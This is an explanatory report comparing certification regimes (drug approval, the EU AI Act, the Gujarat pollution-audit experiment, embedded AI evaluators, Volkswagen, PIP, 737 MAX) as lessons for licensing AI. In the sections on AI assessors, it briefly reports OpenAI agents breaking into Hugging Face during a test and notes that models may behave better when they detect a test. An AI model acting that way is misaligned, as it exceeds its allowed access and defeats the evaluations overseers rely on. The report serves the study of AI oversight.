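William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain in the early 1970s and found that many new drugs reached British patients first. People came to call this delay the drug lag. Sam Peltzman, an economist, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

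Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in Britain as well. When the FDA checked more than 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found over 1,000 ineffective. A fall in the number of new drugs therefore overstates the loss if it includes ineffective drugs like these.

The heart drug practolol shows how difficult it is to estimate the harm from a delay. Wardell estimated that it could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Similar drugs without these side effects did save many lives after heart attacks, so part of the American delay was harmful, even though keeping out practolol itself prevented injuries.

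Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the user fees, by speeding access to drugs, had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm was 56,000 years, based on drugs that the FDA approved under the Act and that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the benefit clearly exceeded the harm. However, the benefit estimate relies on what buyers spent on the drugs, which is a poor measure of health when insurers pay and patients cannot easily judge quality. The harm estimate also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

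The deadlines may have caused safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed some of the dates and found no significant association in the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and still found a significant association.

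Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 of which later had a safety problem such as a withdrawal or a new warning. Problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, and about half as frequent among those reviewed in less than 200 days. The fastest reviews probably involved drugs with unusually clear evidence, so their lower rate does not show that speed makes drugs safer. The higher rate near deadlines suggests that the risk comes from reviewers settling difficult cases at the last moment. An AI licensing law with a fixed time limit would put the same pressure on reviewers to decide in time, unless they could refuse or ask for more time without penalty.

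### The postponement of the EU's high-risk AI rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI before they began to apply. They were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

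The main reason was that companies did not know what they would have to do. The Commission had asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for technical standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. A company that follows the standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without them, each company has to work out for itself, for example, what level of accuracy is appropriate.

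Certifiers, known as notified bodies, were also scarce. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that designate them, and few had been designated under the Act when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. The shortage has a limited effect because the providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, including hiring software, assess their own products. Certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need a notified body if the provider hasn't applied the standards in full, so late standards also increase the demand for certifiers.

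The Commission first proposed that the start date depend on when the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a final limit. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission's proposal on medical devices would largely exempt them from the AI Act's requirements. That would spare device makers a second set of rules and notified bodies some additional work.

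### Scarce reviewers, missing standards and poor applications

Hiring more people shortens a queue only if understaffing caused it. The FDA's record is the best evidence that hiring can shorten a queue, although new reviewers take time to train. An AI regulator would need to recruit reviewers well before its licensing rules took effect, and it would compete with AI companies for them.

More reviewers would have done little to reduce delays under the AI Act, because they would have had no agreed requirements to check against. They might even have made decisions less consistent, as each notified body developed its own interpretation. The Commission found such differences between notified bodies for medical devices. Standards need engineers, data and agreement about acceptable risk, and a legal deadline cannot guarantee any of them.

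In the medical device system, poor applications cause much of the delay. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies reported in February 2026 that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Manufacturers accounted for 58% of certification time and notified bodies for 42%, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, which summarises data to February 2025. These figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming manufacturers for delays. Manufacturers could reply that the requirements are unclear or that different notified bodies ask for different documents.

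Notified bodies' reasons for refusing applications also suggest that incomplete applications are a bigger problem than the bodies' own lack of resources. They cited an incomplete application 131 times and a lack of resources only 30 times. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had refused only about 3% of applications, and an overloaded notified body may well accept an application and let it wait.

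The FDA discourages poor applications by checking each one within 60 days and refusing to review those that are seriously incomplete. A refused company loses a quarter of its fee, which is more than $1 million at 2026 rates. An AI regulator could do the same, though a fee large enough to deter OpenAI would shut out a university. It could instead publish a template and let developers ask questions before they apply.

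Poor applications also make a shortage of reviewers worse. In the one-reviewer model, suppose incomplete files make the average review 15% longer. A reviewer who was busy 80% of the time is then busy 92% of the time, and the mean wait rises from 4 review times to 11.5, with each review time also 15% longer. Screening out incomplete files could therefore shorten the queue by more than half with no new reviewers.

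## Experiments and statistical studies of certifiers paid by the companies they check

Companies choose and pay many of the certifiers that check their products, so a certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Economists have measured this effect in several industries, most thoroughly in an experiment on pollution auditors in India.

### When leniency pays

A certifier that fails a product that should fail may lose the company's business. Failing the product costs the certifier qV on average, where q is the chance that the company finds a more lenient rival and V is the profit the certifier expects from that company over the coming years. Passing it costs the certifier pL on average, where p is the chance that someone discovers the false approval and L is the resulting loss, which could include damages, other clients and the certifier's right to operate.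 A certifier that cares only about money will pass the product if qV is greater than pL.

If a client is worth $200,000 to a certifier and has a 50% chance of finding a lenient rival, strictness has an expected cost of $100,000. Leniency has the same expected cost if exposure would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening. More competition could raise the client's chance of finding a lenient rival to 90%, and strictness would then have an expected cost of $180,000, making leniency more profitable.

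Those who trust reputation to keep certifiers honest emphasise how much a certifier loses if its failures are exposed. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that large accounting firms are more reliable because they could lose many clients over one exposed failure. But the chance of exposure may be tiny if failures are rare or hard to trace to the certifier. Reputation also works only when the people choosing a certifier want a strict one, whereas the owner of an old car, for example, wants a garage that will pass it.

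Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, money may not be the only cause of their bias, and changing how they are paid might not change what they report.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a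 textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help. From 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, the researchers randomly put 233 under new terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old system.

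Under the new terms, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

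Near the end of the second year, the researchers measured cheating under the old system by sending the same colleges to a sample of the other plants without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones. False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, under the new terms.

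Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the repeat measurements on average. The new terms closed between half and 70% of that gap. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms. This counts against the idea that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors, and the idea that auditors cannot be impartial whatever their incentives.

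About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions directly and found that plants under the new terms also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without checks, auditors could take higher pay and still accept bribes. Repeat measurements would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus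 helped by itself, but it came from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. A government that copied only one change, such as the central fund, could not rely on getting the same result.

The auditors had reason to think the reform was temporary, which may have weakened its effect. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit. The plants were all in one state, where the regulator was willing to punish violations and all sides agreed the audit market was corrupt. The same reform would have less to correct in a cleaner market. Still, the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015 because of the results.

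A second experiment by the same four economists, published in 2018, found that more frequent inspections did not significantly reduce average pollution. The regulator's own staff inspected a random group of Gujarat plants more than twice as often as others. They cited more violations, but they did not find more extreme polluters or impose more costly penalties. The extra visits went to plants at random, whereas inspectors using their own judgement had already been concentrating on the worst ones.

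### Competition between New York garages

New York State requires regular emissions tests for most cars, and private garages carry them out. Tests of older cars matter because vehicles produce over half of carbon monoxide emissions in the United States, as Pierce and Snyder note in a related paper. The state caps the price of a test, so garages have little room to compete on price. They can still compete by making the test easier to pass, for example by connecting the testing equipment to a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

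Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) analysed about 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates, after allowing for characteristics of the cars such as age and mileage.

The records also showed that leniency helped garages keep customers, because motorists whose cars failed were less likely to return to the same garage for the next test. Garages with many rivals nearby lost more of these customers, which corresponds to a higher q in the simple model above. Garages that also do repairs could have profited from failing cars, but the fear of losing customers seems to have been stronger. There was also evidence that new garages used leniency to break into the market.

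This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat in one respect, because nobody assigned competitors at random. Areas with more garages may differ from others in ways missing from the data, such as how well people maintain their cars. The researchers also did not observe cheating directly. But the sample is very large, and the pattern among returning customers is hard to explain unless garages were under pressure to be lenient.

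Accrediting many competing assessors under an AI licensing law would shorten the queue, as OSHA's recognition of UL's rivals did for electrical testing, but it would also give each assessor more reason to please developers. New York's experience suggests that a price cap would not prevent this, since assessors may compete on leniency instead of price.

### Factory audits and credit ratings

Large brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, locked fire exits and unpaid overtime. Sometimes the factory pays for the audit instead of the brand. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

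Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, so the first result could partly reflect real differences in conditions. The result on repeat visits suggests a problem that central payment alone would not fix. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may assume that what was fine last time still is. But a returning auditor also knows the factory better, so requiring assessors to rotate would lose some expertise.

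Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies from one agency that borrowers pay and another that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

Some evidence contradicts the prediction that client fees make auditors lenient. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis (2001) found that the largest American accounting firms reported more cautiously on their larger clients. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and damage to reputation outweighed the value of the fees. Well-funded investors sue accountants when a large company collapses, so a lenient accountant faces both a high probability of being penalized and a large loss. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced no comparable threat.

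Competition between certifiers does not always lower standards. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) studied what happened when Standard & Poor's began rating American insurers, a market that A.M. Best had previously had to itself. Standard & Poor's required a company to be stronger for an equivalent rating, and the better insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades sought the second rating to distinguish themselves. Strong companies will pay for a strict certifier if their customers can tell it from a lenient one. Buyers of AI probably could not do so while no common pass mark exists.

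These studies support the claim that certifiers paid by the companies they check are most likely to be lenient when mistakes rarely come to light, the companies want an easy pass, and nobody with money at stake is watching. They do not show that such certifiers are corrupt in general. AI assessment meets the first condition, since the most feared harms are rare or have not happened. The other two hold only partly, because some developers want credible assessors and many journalists and researchers are watching.

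### How outside assessors work at Anthropic and OpenAI

No US law yet requires an independent assessor to approve an AI model before release. Developers invite assessors and agree the terms with them. The assessors publish findings, but the developer decides what to do with the model. Until recently, most assessors tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, and checks on a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose so early in development.

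In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic was first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists its criteria for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

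METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For an assessment that ended in October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

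METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the redaction right works in practice. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

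METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pollution auditor who hoped to be hired again by the company it was checking would have been less likely to publish such a disagreement.

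In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

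Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. In return, Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee.

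Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so the public could learn of the refusal but not what the employee warned about.

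OpenAI can also delay publication, because its principles for assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix a problem before the assessor reveals it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The same delay would be hard to justify for a finding that the company had misjudged a risk.

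These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

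### How these terms compare with the Gujarat reform

| Term | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | By agreement with Anthropic | By agreement; OpenAI approves staff |
| Payment | The plant pays | Fixed fee from a central fund | No fee; free use of models | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
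| Repeat checks by others | None on a routine basis | 20% of readings | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |
| Control over the report | Goes to the plant and the regulator | Goes to the plant and the regulator | Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal models |

METR and Transluce refuse fees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest and makes them similar to the reformed auditors in this respect. But they cannot do this work without access from the developers. In the simple model, V is then the value of being invited back, which an assessor can lose by annoying a company. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could decline to take part again if unhappy with the findings.

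Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and he thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards for financial auditors. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, but it is only one case, and social ties could still affect which questions an assessor thinks to ask.

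A government could copy the Gujarat terms more closely by assigning assessors itself, paying them from a levy on developers and hiring a second team to repeat part of the work. Some US bills would also license assessors, who would then risk losing their licences. But random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable assessors. The researchers in Gujarat had 42 audit firms to work with in the first year, while OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on METR, and few other organisations have comparable experience. The new audit fee in Gujarat was also nearly double the old average price.

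### What a pollution audit cannot show about judging AI

In Gujarat, an auditor's truthfulness could be checked because an engineering college measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. Any large, systematic difference between the two sets of readings was suspicious. The science of assessing AI is far less settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has an established way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and warns that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature.

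METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A second team could arrive at 1.3 without either team being dishonest or careless. A bonus for matching the second team, like the one in Gujarat, would then reward assessors for guessing the conventional answer. Repeat checks would work better for automated tests, whose scores are easier to reproduce.

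Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audit visits, so a manager could run the pollution filters only on those days. An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, even if no one at the company intended it to. An honest assessor with perfect incentives could still be wrong, and so could a second team that repeated the test, because the model might recognise both tests.

The Gujarat regulator could also act on an audit by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, and the plants that risked the heaviest penalties reduced their pollution most. AI assessors in 2026 have no such power behind them. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

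## Investigations of approvals that failed

A certifier may pass a bad product to keep a client, but investigators of failed approvals have usually found other causes as well. Some companies deceived their certifiers, and some certifiers followed rules that never required them to check where the fault was.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the United States, a carmaker needs no federal safety approval to sell a model, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must first certify the model's emissions. The EPA relies mostly on the maker's own test results. It certified Volkswagen's diesel cars for years. In Europe, the Volkswagen group's cars had type approvals from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain.

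Testers in the US and Europe ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. There, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators call such software a defeat device, and both US and EU law banned it.

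The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, uncovered the problem by paying West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. In 2014 the researchers reported that two Volkswagen cars had exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software, but California's regulator retested the cars and found little improvement. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Withholding approval therefore helped, but only after outsiders had measured cars in normal use.

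According to European Sources Online, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including some 590,000 in the United States, where Volkswagen reached two multi-billion-dollar settlements in 2016. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated that the excess pollution from the group's cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe.

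The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) found that no EU or national authority had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. Authorities and technical services had run only the standard emissions test for type approval. Yet officials had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the test. American regulators had found defeat devices in the 1990s, and Commission officials described one car's results as "a clear case of hard cycle beating".

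Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common practice. Some carmakers weakened emissions controls when the temperature was outside a range close to that of the test, or once the engine had run for about as long as the test. They said this protected the engine, a reason the law accepted in some cases. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that software which reduced emissions control outside 15–33°C was a defeat device.

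Many governments also had carmakers to protect. According to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 11 countries, including France, Italy and Spain, strongly opposed stricter limits for the new road test. The compromise let new models emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre from 2017, although the legal limit was 80. More than half the members of the group that designed the test came from industry. By early 2017 no country had withdrawn an approval or penalised a carmaker over the affair, although Germany's KBA had ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

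The inquiry also found that nothing effectively stopped a carmaker from seeking approval in another country after one had rejected its car. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 now forbids this, requires countries to test cars already on sale, and lets the Commission fine carmakers. It still lets a carmaker choose which authority to apply to first.

### The gap between laboratory and road fuel use

The official figures for fuel use became misleading too, mostly without fraud. The ICCT compared them with records from drivers and found that the average car used about 8% more fuel on the road than its official figure in 2001 and about 40% more in 2015.

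Carmakers had learned to exploit the test's loose rules, for example by taping over gaps in the bodywork and testing at the most favourable temperature. They also fitted technology that saved more fuel in the test than in traffic. Because the test barely changed for two decades, official results improved much faster than the cars' performance on the road.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for cars in September 2017. The gap between official results and normal use shrank to about 8% in 2018, but the ICCT found that it had grown to about 14% by 2022. Updating a test helps only until companies learn to optimise for the new version, so a regulator has to keep measuring the gap.

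### Japan's falsified certification tests

Japan's transport ministry relies partly on carmakers' own tests when it approves car models. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that specialises in small cars, admitted after a whistleblower's report that it had modified the door linings of cars before side-impact tests. An independent committee commissioned by Daihatsu then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensors.

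Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and its Japanese factories stood idle for weeks. The ministry withdrew approval from three models. The committee blamed very tight development schedules, which left engineers no time to repeat a failed test, and managers who paid little attention to certification. It did not find that executives ordered the cheating. Investigators had reached a similar conclusion about the truck maker Hino, another Toyota affiliate, which faked emissions data for about 20 years. According to IET, they found that Hino's engineers felt unable to challenge their superiors.

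The transport minister then told all domestic carmakers to investigate themselves and announced a committee to re-examine the country's vehicle rules, according to CarSifu's *Japan demands auto industry probe as scandals rile Toyota units*. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha all admitted irregularities. Toyota argued that some of its tests had been harsher than the law required, including one that hit the car with a heavier trolley. It later reported checking all its domestic models from the past ten years and finding no new cases. Within weeks, ministry inspectors found irregularities in seven more Toyota models.

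Most of the cars seem to have been safe. The ministry retested Daihatsu's current models and let the company resume shipping them by April 2024. But Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 cars because their doors might not unlock after a side collision. Nobody could have known which models had a problem without valid tests, and firing an airbag with a timer doesn't test whether the car's sensors would fire it in a crash. The known harm was mainly to the companies, their suppliers and customers waiting for cars, rather than to people in crashes.

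### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women worldwide. Many contained cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in the approved design. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had reviewed the design file and certified PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking the implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on finished implants. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it made.

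French surgeons noticed that PIP breast implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 the national regulator inspected the factory and found that the company was filling them with industrial silicone. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that PIP implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others but found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

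PIP became insolvent, so patients sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 in Germany (European Court of Justice, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but had to investigate if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim compensation from them (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

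Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, though in another case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable. French courts were more willing to blame the certifier. In 2013 a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. After several appeals, a Paris court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. These cases took a decade or more, so the threat of liability is a slow way to discipline a certifier. Its strength also depends on the country.

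The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 filled the gap in the old rules by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices.

### The software that changed during the 737 MAX's certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software that pushed the nose down, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

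Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees known as authorized representatives, who check designs on the agency's behalf. Regulators around the world delegate work in this way, partly because companies employ many of the experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that delegation can be safe if the regulator supervises it well. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had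 too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the plane.

MCAS began as a fairly mild function for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let it move the plane's tail surface much further at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not tell the FAA's certification engineers about the changes, although the agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked over a wider range (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

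Boeing also had evidence that its assumptions about pilots were wrong. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond to a fault of this kind within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that at least four authorized representatives knew this, and the committee had no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to report it. Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737.

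The FAA kept all decisions about MCAS for itself when it reviewed the redesigned plane. According to the FAA (2020), more than 40 full-time staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. Because the review covered one troubled system on an otherwise familiar plane, it is a warning against underestimating the cost of a thorough review.

In December 2020, Congress passed a certification law that banned undue pressure on employees who do delegated work (Congressional Research Service, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The law also required the FAA to approve those employees directly (Business Traveler USA, *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*). An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

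### Predictable tests, company data and late changes

Volkswagen knew what the emissions test involved, and PIP knew when its auditors would arrive. Daihatsu's engineers knew which measurements the ministry needed and could prepare a car to produce them. A regulator can keep a published test that different laboratories can repeat, and add unannounced checks under conditions the company cannot predict.

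All four certifiers also depended on information from the company. This saves money, but the company may leave out the fact that matters most. An FAA engineer reading Boeing's submissions, for example, had no way to know about the 10-second simulator test. A duty to report all relevant results, including unfavourable ones, would help more than another review of the same documents.

Late changes mattered most for the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed. It also criticised the rule under which the FAA reassesses only the changed parts of an existing design and the parts they affect. The FAA had accepted partial reviews of the 737 for half a century. The rule worked for separate changes but missed how several changes could interact.

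### Capture and plain error

A regulator can miss a danger because it lacks information, staff or imagination. Capture is a better explanation when officials know about a problem and still protect the company. These failures need different remedies. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, gives them less reason to be lenient, but a randomly assigned laboratory running the standard emissions test would still have passed Volkswagen's cars.

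The EPA had little reason to protect a German carmaker and still missed the software for years, so European authorities could have missed it without being captured by the industry. Capture better explains their weak response to the known gap between laboratory and road emissions, and the campaign by several governments for looser limits. In Japan the ministry seems to have trusted its carmakers too much, but it punished them once it knew. PIP defrauded TÜV Rheinland, which had followed rules that required little of it. PIP also paid TÜV Rheinland's fees, which may have made it less curious, but the courts did not need to establish that.

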